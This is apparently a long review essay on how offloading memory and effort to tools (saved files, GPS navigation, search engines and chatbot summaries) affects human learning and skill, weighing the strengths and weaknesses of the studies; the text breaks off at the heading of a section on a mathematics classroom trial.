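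People may be able to use a tool and still remember the material, but in this experiment remembering seems to have taken time. The warned students who had to look back after every object spent about ten seconds longer on each pattern than the unwarned ones, which eliminated the speed advantage of heavy offloading.

The warning had a less consistent effect on students who could choose how often to look back. In the second experiment, warned students looked back less and remembered more. In the third, the warning made no clear difference to how often students looked back or how much they remembered.

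In all three experiments, offloading affected memory for particular pictures, which is different from the ability to memorise pictures. After the copying task in the first experiment, both groups scored about the same on two tests of short-term memory, although a general ability would not be expected to decline in under an hour. The copying experiments support the claim that people who write down a phone number may not know it, but not the claim that people who write down every phone number may become worse at learning numbers.

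Offloading one thing can also make it easier to remember something else. Storm and Stone (2015), in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, studied what happens when people save a computer file before learning something new. Stone and Storm's *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning* describes the experiments in detail. Twenty students studied a file of ten words, saved it or closed it without saving, then studied a second file and took a test on it. Students recalled 43% of the second file after saving the first, compared with 33% after not saving it.

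Saving the first list helped students remember the second only when they trusted that they could reopen the file. In another experiment, some students found that they could not reopen the files they had saved, and these students recalled 35% of the second list whether or not they had saved the first. Saving also made no difference when the first list had only two words, presumably because two words take up little memory. These results fit the opportunity-cost account of effort, since people gained from offloading only when it freed memory they could use for the second list.

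Runge, Frings and Tempel (2020) replicated the result in three experiments, reported in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory*. Fellers and Storm (2024) showed in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset* that people can benefit without saving a whole list.

It is less clear whether people remembered more in total. Stone and Storm let students study a saved list again before testing them on it, and left those scores out of their analysis, so the experiments do not show how much saving made students forget. It probably made them forget some of the list, since Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they think the saving is reliable. A person who saves the minutes of one meeting may follow the next meeting better but remember less of the first. They would be worse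 off only if the computer failed or the next meeting wasn't worth following.

### One rule that produces both harms

The experiments suggest that people learn less when they do less of the mental work themselves. A simple model shows how, as a result, a beginner could miss out on learning and an expert could lose skill. The model's numbers are invented.

Let *S* be a person's unaided skill, from 0 to 100, and let *u* be the share of the work that the tool does, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). After each session, skill changes as follows:

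new *S* = *S* + 0.10 × (1 − *u*) × (100 − *S*) − 0.02 × *u* × *S*

People gain more skill from practice when they do more of the work themselves and have more left to learn. They lose more skill from disuse when a tool does more of the work and they have more skill to lose.

For example, in the first session, a novice with a skill of 40 whose tool does 80% of the work gains 0.10 × 0.2 × 60 = 1.2 points from practice and loses 0.02 × 0.8 × 40 = 0.64 points from disuse, ending at 40.56. An expert who starts at 80 with the same tool gains only 0.10 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.4 points and loses 0.02 × 0.8 × 80 = 1.28, ending at 79.12. The table shows their skill levels after ten sessions. In the last column, the tool still does 80% of the work, but the loss from disuse is set to zero.

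| Person | Skill at the start | No tool | Tool does 80% | Tool does 80%, no loss from disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40 | 79.1 | 44.8 | 51.0 |
| Expert | 80 | 93.0 | 72.5 | 83.7 |

The novice improves by almost 5 points with the tool but would have improved by 39 without it. The difference of about 34 points is forgone learning. The expert falls by 7.5 points, which is skill loss, and also misses the 13 points that unaided practice would have added.

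The two harms depend on different assumptions. Forgone learning follows from the assumption, expressed by the factor (1 − *u*), that people learn only from the work they do themselves. If disuse causes no loss, the novice still reaches only 51.0, 28 points short of 79.1, but the expert improves slightly instead of losing skill. Anyone who claims that tools make experts worse therefore has to show both that practice builds skills and that skills fade without use. The experiments on generation and retrieval support the first assumption but not the second, because none of them followed skilled people who then stopped practising.

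Whether an expert gets worse also depends on how much of the work the tool does. With these numbers, an expert at 80 would hold steady if the tool did about 56% of the work, and would improve if it did less. The novice would get worse only if the tool did more than about 88%. If the tool did 80%, both would eventually settle at a skill level of about 56, so the novice would improve and the expert would get worse.

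The model simplifies real practice by treating all work alike. Under its assumptions, a tool that saves an accountant an hour of typing does as much damage as one that saves an hour of working out which costs are deductible. The model also leaves out the forgetting that happens between sessions, with or without a tool.

The most serious simplification is probably using a single number for skill. Bjork (2009) describes a "new theory of disuse", developed with Elizabeth Bjork, that separates *storage strength*, or how well someone has learned something, from *retrieval strength*, or how easily it currently comes to mind. Disuse lowers retrieval strength in this theory but leaves storage strength intact. A pianist who returns after ten years away may at first play no better than a second-year student, but should improve much faster. If the theory is right, an expert who falls from 80 to 72.5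 may need only a little practice to recover, while a novice at 44.8 still has much to learn.

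## Satellite navigation and spatial memory

Drivers have used satellite navigation (usually called GPS, after the American Global Positioning System) long enough for researchers to study its effects on both route learning and general navigational ability. There is much more evidence that people fail to learn routes than that their general ability declines.

### A mental map and a chain of turns

People who find their own way can rely on a mental map or on a chain of turns. A mental map shows where a town's landmarks lie in relation to each other, for example that the station is north of the park and the hospital is east of both. A chain of turns is a list of what to do at each point, such as going left at the bakery and right at the lights. Either will get a person to work, but if roadworks close the street after the bakery, they need the map to work out a detour rather than guess.

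Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, call navigating by a mental map the spatial memory strategy and following a learned chain of turns the stimulus-response strategy. The mental map depends on the hippocampus, while the chain of turns depends on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits such as riding a bicycle. A chain of turns is rigid, but it suits a daily commute because the driver can follow it automatically.

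Spoken directions resemble a chain of turns. An instruction such as "Turn right at the next intersection" pairs a place with an action without indicating where the driver is in the city. Dahmani and Bohbot therefore expected heavy GPS users to favour chains of turns even without a device. But a driver who has learned a chain must recall each turn, whereas a driver with GPS only has to wait for the next instruction. Even after two hundred trips, the GPS user may have learned neither the chain of turns nor a mental map.

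### Travelling with GPS, with a map or from experience

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes an early experiment in which Toru Ishikawa and colleagues asked 66 people to walk to six places in a city. The routes were short, between 157 and 325 yards, and each had three turns. Twenty-two people used a phone with GPS and 23 used a paper map. The other 21 walked each route with a researcher and then had to find the way alone.

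The GPS users stopped more often, walked further and moved more slowly than the map users. The people who had already walked the routes did best. Afterwards, the GPS users were also worse at judging directions and drawing a map than the people whom a researcher had shown the way, according to Miola, Muffato and colleagues in *GPS use and navigation ability*.

This was hardly a trade-off, since GPS didn't make people faster. That was partly because the phones of the time were unfamiliar and their screens were often too small to show both the walker's position and the destination. The comparison was also unequal, because the people who learned most had walked every route twice.

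Experiments by Stefan Münzer and colleagues fit the trade-off better. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* reports that in the team's 2006 study, people with mobile navigation tools remembered the locations and directions of intersections less well than people with maps. In a 2012 experiment that Miola and colleagues summarise, people who received GPS-style directions made fewer wayfinding errors than people with a map or a compass but learned less about the layout. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that after hearing turn-by-turn directions in a driving simulator, people were worse at recognising scenes from the drive and took longer when they tried to repeat the route.

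Experimental results are mixed. When Ishikawa studied the question again in 2019, people travelled less efficiently with GPS than with a paper map but judged directions equally well afterwards.

### What the pooled results measure

Miola and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of GPS and navigation and pooled the results of 18. They expressed each result as a correlation, where a negative number means that GPS use was associated with poorer navigation.

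| What the studies measured | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Wayfinding (following or finding routes) | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |

Miola and colleagues' correlation of −0.18 combines experiments comparing people with and without GPS and surveys of people's habits, and the two kinds of study gave different results. If the correlation had come only from comparing two equal groups, one with GPS and one without, it would mean a gap of about 0.37 SD in what they knew about the place.

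In six experiments, researchers compared what people knew about a place after travelling through it with GPS or by some other means. GPS users knew less in two experiments, more in two and about the same in two. The two results favouring GPS are weak. In one experiment, people could use GPS during the test. In the other, GPS users drew more paths on their maps than people who had asked for directions, but no more landmarks. The other five studies were correlational, and in all of them people who used GPS more tended to know less about an environment. These studies provide the most consistent evidence, but they can't show whether GPS caused the difference.

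We can learn little about unaided ability from the wayfinding result, because in eight of the nine wayfinding experiments people had the GPS on while researchers measured how well they found the way. Researchers found that GPS helped in six of those eight, and the other two were Ishikawa's. Miola and colleagues also judged that 16 of the 23 studies had a moderate or high risk of bias, often because researchers had not shown that their navigation tests were reliable.

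### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot asked whether years of GPS use affect people in places where they have never used it. They tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions, and measured how often the drivers relied on GPS and how dependent on it they felt. The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without a navigation aid.

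In one maze, twelve paths led away from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the background. The drivers saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and had to learn which path in each pair led to an object. Dahmani and Bohbot then paired the paths differently but left the objects where they were. Suppose an object lay down the left-hand path of a pair near the pyramids. One driver might have a mental map of where that path lay in relation to the pyramids, while another might remember to go left on seeing them. When the path was paired with its other neighbour, it became the right-hand path. The driver with the mental map would still find the object, but the other would go left and miss it.

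The other maze had eight paths. Drivers collected objects from four of them while barriers blocked the rest, then had to find the remaining objects with all eight open. Once they had learned this, a wall hid the landmarks, which should have hindered anyone relying on a mental map. Finally, the drivers drew a map of the maze and explained how they had solved it.

Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on five of the eleven measures. GPS hours correlated at −0.22 with scores in the first round of re-paired paths, −0.22 with the quality of drivers' maps and −0.20 with their use of a map-like strategy. Heavier users also noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and used fewer (−0.21). However, they took no longer to learn either maze. GPS hours also had almost no correlation (0.04) with errors after the wall hid the landmarks, although drivers who ignored landmarks should have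 made fewer errors than others at that stage.

These results are weak. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided intervals, which test for an effect only in the expected direction. With 50 people, a correlation must be about 0.28 or stronger to reach the usual 5% threshold in a standard two-sided test, and none of the five is that strong. Over the whole study, including the follow-up, 16 of 55 correlations between GPS habits and maze performance met the researchers' own standard. Chance alone would probably produce fewer, but many of the measures overlap, so the 16 are not independent evidence.

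About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back. They hadn't planned a follow-up, and many of the drivers had moved away or were unreachable, so only 13 returned. Among them, hours of GPS use since the first visit correlated negatively with changes in map-drawing performance (−0.52) and in the number of landmarks used (−0.32). The strongest correlation (−0.68) was with the change in scores in the second round of re-paired paths, which partly tests whether people learn from their mistakes in the first. With so few people, that figure is very uncertain (confidence interval −0.91 to −0.10).

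The follow-up only partly repeated the original findings. At the first visit, participants with more GPS hours scored lower in the first round of re-paired paths, but GPS hours had no clear relation to scores in the second. Three years later, they scored lower in the second round instead, and the correlation for the first round was 0.05. The results for map drawing and landmarks used were more consistent. Even those correlations don't show that heavy users got worse, since light users could have improved more.

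Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use probably caused the difference. They reason that if poor navigators had turned to GPS for help, heavy users should have rated their own sense of direction as poor. But the correlation between lifetime GPS hours and self-rated sense of direction was only 0.07, so heavy users apparently didn't think they needed the help.

That argument works only if people know how good they are at navigating, and these drivers apparently didn't. Their self-ratings had no clear relation to their performance in the eight-path maze. In the twelve-path maze, people with higher self-ratings learned faster but then scored lower when the paths were paired differently. A driver could be bad at forming mental maps, be unaware of it and still use GPS a lot because it makes trips go more smoothly. The follow-up can't rule this out either. The confidence interval for the relation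 between GPS hours and changes in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, too wide to show even the direction of the relation. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small group.

### Who uses GPS, and for what

Hours of use are also a crude measure of how much navigating people hand over to the app. A commuter who keeps it open to watch for traffic jams may log as many hours as one who waits for every instruction, but the first still practises finding the way.

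Topete and colleagues asked 249 people how often they used GPS to get turn-by-turn directions, plan a route in advance, check time and traffic, and find a stop such as a petrol station. On a scale from 0 (never) to 2 (often or always), they averaged 1.21 for time and traffic and 0.96 for turn-by-turn directions. People with a poor sense of direction used every function more, but people with good and poor senses of direction alike reported using GPS less as a place became more familiar. If those reports are accurate, most people don't leave all their navigation to GPS indefinitely.

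Only 61 of the 249 participants took an objective test, Virtual Silcton, in which people follow set routes around a virtual campus, then point towards buildings they can't see and place them on a map. Those who felt more dependent on GPS tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.34). The correlation with turn-by-turn use was weaker, at −0.23, and could have been due to chance. The correlation with use for route planning was almost zero. Feeling dependent is partly a judgement about one's own ability, so it unsurprisingly predicts test scores better than use does.

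Other researchers disagree about whether GPS use and spatial memory are related at all. In *GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities*, Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues (2019) tested whether long-term GPS users are worse at rotating objects in their minds and imagining other viewpoints, and therefore worse at learning new places. The results fitted that account, but Topete and colleagues point out that the study measured GPS use with a single question.

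A much larger study found that people who relied heavily on GPS did no better or worse than others at finding their way in a video game. *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) describes this research by Emre Yavuz and colleagues, in which 822 Americans played Sea Hero Quest, a game where players look at a map and then steer a boat from memory. In *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022), 108 students studied a building on a street map and then tried to find it on a rotated one. Students who depended more on GPS were no slower or less accurate, though in some analyses their eyes stopped at more points along the way.

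The largest of these studies, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025), tested 895 drivers with an average age of 71, a group in which the effects of disuse might be clearest. More frequent GPS users rated their own orientation as worse, but they did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory. About 12% of the GPS users had it on for whole journeys along familiar routes. They also scored no worse on the orientation tests than people who never used GPS, although this habit seems the most likely to do harm.

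GPS users also drove more, about 6,900 miles a year compared with 5,500 for non-users. Among people with poor wayfinding ability, those who used GPS also got around more. This complicates the argument that GPS deprives people of practice, because a 75-year-old who would stay at home without it loses no practice by using it and may get some from the extra trips. The study can't show that GPS caused the extra driving, though, because people who drive a lot have more reason to use it.

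### Designs that keep people oriented

Other kinds of directions might let people learn a place even if turn-by-turn directions don't. Dahmani and Bohbot suggest adding landmarks to the instructions, so that a driver told to "turn left at the church" has a reason to look for it. Dickmann, Korte and colleagues (2026), in *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, propose making landmarks and boundaries stand out more on digital maps. They write that no widely adopted system yet combines the convenience of GPS with a way to counter the decline in people's orientation skills.

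A more radical design replaces turn-by-turn directions with an audio beacon, a sound in the user's headphones that seems to come from the destination. Walkers know which way the destination lies but have to choose the streets themselves. Clemenson and colleagues reported that walkers formed more accurate mental maps with the beacon than with turn-by-turn directions.

Navigation aids that show the direction to a destination but give no turns have drawbacks. In *Methods for Presenting Destinations in Pedestrian Tourist Navigation*, Takahashi and Ishikawa found that people with a poor sense of direction tended to walk further when a phone showed only an arrow towards the destination, so the people who most need help may get the least from this design. Dahmani and Bohbot describe a 2013 experiment by Gardony and colleagues in which an aid that gave the distance and direction to a target, but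 no turns, still impaired people's memory of the place, apparently because it divided their attention.

Recent virtual-reality experiments tested whether extra information about direction or layout helps people learn. Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg (2025), in *This is not the way*, had people walk through Virtual Silcton on a treadmill in a headset. In the first experiment, 29 people could look at a compass at any time and 27 had none. When they later pointed towards buildings they couldn't see, the compass group missed by 41 degrees on average and the others by 39, compared with the 90 degrees expected from random guessing.

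A compass may have been too abstract, so Yüksel and colleagues then showed some participants a mountain range on the horizon and gave the rest a compass. The mountain group missed by 33 degrees and the compass group by 40. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Many participants seem to have paid little attention to either cue. When asked to point towards the mountains or in the compass direction, they missed by 63 degrees on average.

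In *Does viewing a top-down map facilitate spatial learning from navigation*, Ding, Chan and Saunders (2026) tested maps instead. In their first experiment, 32 people explored one virtual city after seeing its street plan for 30 seconds before each round, and a similar city without a plan. The plan made no clear difference to how well they pointed to places or drew a map. The result was the same in a village with irregular paths, and when people repeatedly saw a more detailed map. With 32 people, the researchers were likely to detect an effect of about 0.5 SD but could easily have missed a smaller one.

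None of these experiments compared the extra information with ordinary GPS directions, so they don't show that a beacon or a landmark-based system would fail. People in the compass experiments followed red arrows on the road, so they didn't need to know where north was to choose a turn. That may be why adding a compass did so little, though no experiment here tested this explanation directly. A beacon is different because people have to use it to decide how to reach the destination.

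### From one route to a general ability

A driver who follows spoken directions to a new office will probably learn less about the route than one who uses a map or works it out. Not every experiment found this, but those that did are more convincing than those that found a benefit. They measured what people failed to learn about a particular place, which the driver could presumably learn by making the trip a few times with the phone switched off.

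It would be much more serious if thousands of guided trips made the driver worse at learning any new place. Only two of the studies that Miola and colleagues reviewed followed people over time. One was Dahmani and Bohbot's, with its 13 returning drivers. In the other, Fajnerová and colleagues had people use smart glasses with GPS for about three hours a week over three months. Afterwards, they judged directions and found their way about as well as people who had not used the glasses. That counts against a rapid decline, but Miola and colleagues rated the study as having a high risk of bias, and about 40 hours of use is very little compared with ten years of daily driving.

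Years of GPS use may weaken people's general ability to navigate, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people learn less about the particular routes they travel with it. Topete and colleagues report that in Ishikawa's 2019 study, people who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered routes less well, even after Ishikawa accounted for their sense of direction and spatial aptitude. But the navigation test had only three trials, and people had chosen for themselves how much to use GPS.

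## Search engines and memory for facts

People use the name "Google effect" for two ideas. The first is that people forget facts they expect to find again, such as the capital of Madagascar. This might be sensible, since memorising takes effort and the phone is nearly always there. The second, which would be more worrying, is that years of searching make people worse at remembering things they can't look up. The experiments that made the Google effect famous tested only the first idea.

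### Four experiments without a search engine

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published those experiments in 2011 as *Google Effects on Memory*. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the experiments didn't involve the internet.

The first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Students answered one set of easy trivia questions and one set of hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. After each set, they saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to show the colour. Some words were related to computers, such as "browser", and others were not, such as "hammer". A word that is already on someone's mind tends to distract them from its colour. The students responded more slowly to the computer words, especially after hard questions, which suggested that not knowing an answer had made them think of looking it up.

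In the second experiment, students typed trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Some were led to believe the computer would save the statements, and others that it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased later recalled more of them. Asking students to memorise the statements made no clear difference. In the study by Grinschgl and colleagues, however, warning people about a memory test helped some of those who copied pictures.

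After each statement in the third experiment, students saw a message that the computer had saved it, saved it in a named folder or erased it. They recognised the erased statements best, but when asked what had happened to each statement, they were more accurate about the saved ones.

In the fourth experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with generic names such as "facts" and "data". Students later named the right folder for about half of the statements but could write down only about a quarter of the statements. The popular claim that people now remember where to find information better than the information itself comes from this result, but the comparison was uneven. Students got a hint when asked about the folders (which folder held the statement about the ostrich?) but had to recall the statements without one. They also had a one-in-six chance of guessing the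 right folder.

### Memory shared between people

The experiments were based on *transactive memory*, an idea that Daniel Wegner, one of the three researchers, had proposed in the 1980s. People who live or work together divide up what they remember. In a couple, one partner might keep track of relatives' birthdays and the other of when the car needs a service. Each has to remember only some of the facts and which ones the other knows, so together they can remember more than either could alone. Columbia University's *Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google* describes the internet as a primary form of this shared memory.

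Spouses rely on each other to remember different things, such as birthdays and the car, so both still have plenty to learn. A search engine doesn't rely on its user in this way, and Adrian Ward, a psychologist who studied with Wegner, asked in Nature in 2025 why anyone should memorize a fact when a search may be faster than their own memory. Knowing where to look also matters less with a search engine than with folders. Someone who has forgotten which website described the ostrich's eye can type "ostrich eye" and find another. The fourth experiment is therefore more like using an office filing system than using Google, and the British Psychological Society suggested that students might have behaved the same way if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends.

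### Which results held up

The colour-naming experiment has held up worst in replications. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from the two journals, and this was one of those that did not replicate. They tested 104 people and then another 130. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, the result was in the expected direction both times. But if there were no real effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 26% of the time in the first round and 45% with both rounds combined.

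Sparrow objected to three features of the replication. The team showed people the same words repeatedly, had them memorise one number for a whole block of words instead of a new number before each word, as in the original, and used computer words from 2006, the year of the original experiment. The team had asked the original researchers for their materials and received none. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, addressed all three objections and still found no effect. People were predicted to respond more slowly to computer words after hard questions, but in the main analysis of 89 people, responses took 821 milliseconds for computer words and 825 for other words. Most participants said they would normally look up a hard question online, and the effect was absent in that group too.

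Hesselmann also found problems in the original analysis. The 2011 paper reports its central result for only four words, Google and Yahoo compared with Target and Nike, without explaining the choice. Each student saw each word only once after each set of questions, so the result depended on a few key presses per person. It is also unclear whether the experiment had 46 participants or 69. People may still think of Google when they are stuck, but the colour-naming experiment is poor evidence that they do.

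The finding that people remember erased statements better than saved ones has held up better, although researchers at a 2018 psychology conference described repeated failures to find it, according to The Hechinger Report. In 2021, Schooler and Storm suggested a reason. Before the memory test, they had people practise on a computer, where saved information was available when needed for some people but not for others. Only people whose practice had shown that saving worked remembered saved statements less well than deleted ones. A second experiment with a reliable computer gave the same result across ten topics. Runge and colleagues also found that people remembered verbal material less well after saving it.

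If Schooler and Storm are right, some of the replications may have failed because participants didn't trust a stranger's computer. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* points out that the 2011 researchers reported the effect without this kind of practice, so it is odd that it should be necessary. Still, the role of trust makes sense, since people are unlikely to rely on a device that often loses what they save.

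### What a meta-analysis adds

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles covering 30,889 participants, and described the overall effect as moderate. They also sorted the comparisons into five categories. A positive number means a stronger Google effect.

| Category | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load (demands on working memory) | 0.73 | 0.22 to 1.24 |
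| Patterns of behaviour | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Confidence in one's own memory and thinking | 0.91 | 0.23 to 1.59 |
| Cognitive measurement | 0.56 | −0.15 to 1.28 |
| Brain and body measurements | 1.01 | −0.12 to 2.13 |

By Cohen's benchmarks, these effects range from small to large, but it is hard to tell what produces them. Gong and Yang's cognitive load category includes a study of having a smartphone within reach and another of smartphone-based memory training for older people. Their patterns of behaviour category includes a study of internet search and memory, but also a comparison of reading on screen and on paper. Neither category's average therefore cleanly measures how well people remember facts they have looked up. The category with the largest clear effect is about confidence, which can rise while memory stays the same. The individual results range from −0.85 to 4.38 SD, and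 an effect of 4.38 would mean that the two groups' scores hardly overlapped.

The analysis of moderators, factors that might make the effect larger or smaller, is weaker still. Gong and Yang write that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers, and stronger among people who know less and people who have used the internet before. But they list no statistical test of these differences. They did test publication year, region, age, sex, sample size and type of study, and only region mattered, explaining about 13% of the variation.

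Gong and Yang may even have interpreted their regional result backwards. They conclude that North Americans are especially susceptible, based on a coefficient of −1.04. They give coefficients for North America and Europe but not for Asia, so each one presumably shows the difference from Asia. If so, the negative sign means that the effect was smaller in North America than in Asia.

Gong and Yang also don't say how many of the 35 comparisons rely on people's own reports of heavy internet use. Some of the studies they discuss probably do, such as one of problematic internet use among adolescents and another of internet use in old age. Those studies would have the same problem as surveys of GPS habits, since people with poor memories may have more reason to search. The meta-analysis is therefore a poor guide to how much searching weakens memory, and experiments that assign people to search are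 more useful.

### Feeling knowledgeable after a search

In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil asked some people to look up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and others to manage without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, such as hurricanes. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, even though their searches had taught them nothing about those subjects.

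Fisher describes nine experiments, which addressed several simpler explanations. The effect remained when both groups spent the same time and saw the same content, according to the paper's summary, quoted in Information Literacy (2015), a blog on information skills. General overconfidence didn't explain the effect. It also appeared when people's searches turned up nothing useful, so it can't have come from anything they read.

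Eliseev and Marsh replicated the finding in four experiments in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (2023). People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than did people who read the same explanations without searching. Elizabeth Marsh's work suggests that the list of results may be responsible. Glancing at the previews and choosing one makes the page feel familiar before people have read it, and they may mistake this familiarity for knowledge. If so, replacing the list with a single AI summary could change this overconfidence, but Nature reported in 2025 that researchers didn't yet know whether it would get worse.

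These findings suggest that people may not notice when they have failed to learn something. A student who looks up five causes of the First World War may feel ready for an exam but remember only two of them the next morning. The findings do not show that searching harms memory.

### Searching compared with getting the text

In *Information without knowledge* (2021), which The Hechinger Report describes, Fisher and colleagues found that people who searched for a text online scored lower on a quiz about it than people who were given the text. This held across five experiments, and the searchers were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. They also did worse than people who reached the text by clicking a link. If making an effort helps people remember, searching should have improved their scores. In one task, participants learned about treatment options for autism. Some had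 to use Google to find a particular page on the American Psychological Association's website and paste in its address to prove they had reached it, while others were given the text.

The comparison with the link is informative because the two groups differed only in whether they searched. Both read a web page and could presumably have found it again. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people store less in memory once they see how reliably Google can supply it. Another possibility is that searching uses up attention that would otherwise go to reading. Either way, typing "autism treatment apa" gives a person practice at finding the page but not at recalling what it says, which is what the quiz tested.

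### Web links compared with chatbot summaries

A person who searches the web still has to open several pages, decide what matters and combine the information, whereas a chatbot supplies a finished summary. Melumad and Yun (2025) tested what people lose when a chatbot does this work, running seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

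Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people learned about planting a vegetable garden from either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote advice for an imagined friend. In the second, 1,979 people could enter only one query, and everyone received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third, people prepared advice on living more healthily using either ordinary Google results or Google's AI Overview, so that the brand of the tool couldn't explain the difference between the groups.

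People who used summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, spent less time writing it and felt less ownership of it. Their texts were shorter, less original and more alike. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it had come from. They found the advice based on summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*, 2025). Adding live web links to the summaries didn't remove the differences.

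At first sight, this contradicts the work of Fisher and colleagues. In their experiments people learned more when someone gave them the text, while in those of Melumad and Yun people learned more when they had to search. But Fisher's participants were looking for one specified page, and everyone read that page in the end. Melumad and Yun's web searchers had several sources to choose from and combine. Together, the experiments suggest that hunting for a page teaches people little about its contents, while working through several pages may teach them more than reading someone else's synthesis. (The two teams also measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

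Melumad and Yun measured learning mostly through participants' own reports and the advice they wrote. Someone who spent ten minutes researching vegetable gardens would probably write more than someone who spent five, whichever tool they used, but might have forgotten just as much a week later. The reported results include no delayed test of memory. Participants also received the same payment regardless of the quality of their advice, so many had little reason to go beyond a summary that looked complete, whereas someone with a real garden might ask the chatbot many more questions.

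The result does have some support elsewhere. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) compared students who researched a scientific question using a chatbot with students who used a search engine. The chatbot users found the work less demanding but went into less depth. That trade-off may be a good one for someone who only needs a single fact, such as when to plant tomatoes.

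### A change in what people store, or a weaker memory?

Many memory researchers think the broader fears go too far. Marsh told Nature that claims such as "Google is making us stupid" are "overstatements". Daniel Schacter of Harvard, who has reviewed the research, sees convincing evidence that technology affects memory in particular tasks, such as remembering a photographed object, which is a much narrower conclusion than that the internet is weakening memory in general. The McGill office notes that the phrase "digital amnesia" itself came from Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity company that sells products to protect the data on people's devices.

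By contrast, Johnston, Oakley and colleagues argue in *The Memory Paradox* (2025) that people who offload more knowledge exercise and develop their own minds less, and that this helps explain why IQ scores have recently fallen in some developed countries. But Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that scores in Norway peaked among men born in the mid-1970s, who took the test as conscripts before Google existed. Search engines therefore can't have started that decline, though they could have made a later one worse.

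People who remember less of what a computer saves can still have excellent memories. The students in the 2011 experiments could remember the erased statements, and how much Schooler and Storm's participants remembered depended on whether saving worked. That looks more like a choice about what to store, perhaps an unconscious one, than a loss of ability. Remembering less can also be useful, since saving one list helped people learn the next.

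To detect weaker memory, researchers would need to test heavy searchers on facts those people know they can't look up. Suppose people who rarely search recall 30% of saved facts and 40% of erased ones. The invented figures below show what might happen to similar people after a year of heavy searching.

| Group | Saved facts recalled | Erased facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely search | 30% | 40% |
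| Search heavily and store less of what they can find again | 15% | 40% |
| Search heavily and have a weaker memory | 15% | 25% |

Both groups of heavy searchers would score the same on saved facts, so the test would also need erased facts to distinguish them. Researchers would also have to choose at random which participants search heavily, and test everyone before and after.

The closest thing to such a trial is a 2009 randomized study by Slegers and colleagues, cited by Gong and Yang, that gave computer and internet training to healthy older adults who had never been online. It found no evidence that learning to search affected their cognitive abilities. This is somewhat reassuring, but the participants had relied on their own memories for most of their lives, so the result is weak evidence about a twelve-year-old who has always had a phone.

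Storing less in memory can have drawbacks even if the ability to remember stays intact. Benjamin Storm told UC Santa Cruz (2018) that people who get used to Google retrieve information from memory less often, and so lose the chance to build "deeper, higher-level learning structures". For example, a doctor can look up whether two drugs interact, but only after suspecting that they might, which depends on what the doctor already knows. So although a drug's dose and its mechanism are equally easy to look up, it may be efficient to forget the dose but unwise to forget the mechanism.

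People may keep most of the benefit of searching if they try to answer first. The Hechinger Report describes a 2021 experiment in which people who tried to solve a programming problem before using Google did better later than those who could search immediately, especially if they already had some programming experience. In a follow-up the next year, people again remembered more when they thought before searching, but about four in five preferred to search first.

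## AI answers that replace practice

A chatbot can usually write a solution to a specific homework question in seconds, whereas a search engine is unlikely to have one. A student who copies the solution gets the marks without producing an answer, recalling a method or correcting a mistake. If those activities build skill, the student should later do worse without the chatbot than classmates who did the work themselves. Researchers have looked for this loss in classrooms, in online experiments and in the records of a commercial mathematics platform. They have mostly found it, though it is often smaller than the best-known figures.

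### A trial in Turkish mathematics classes

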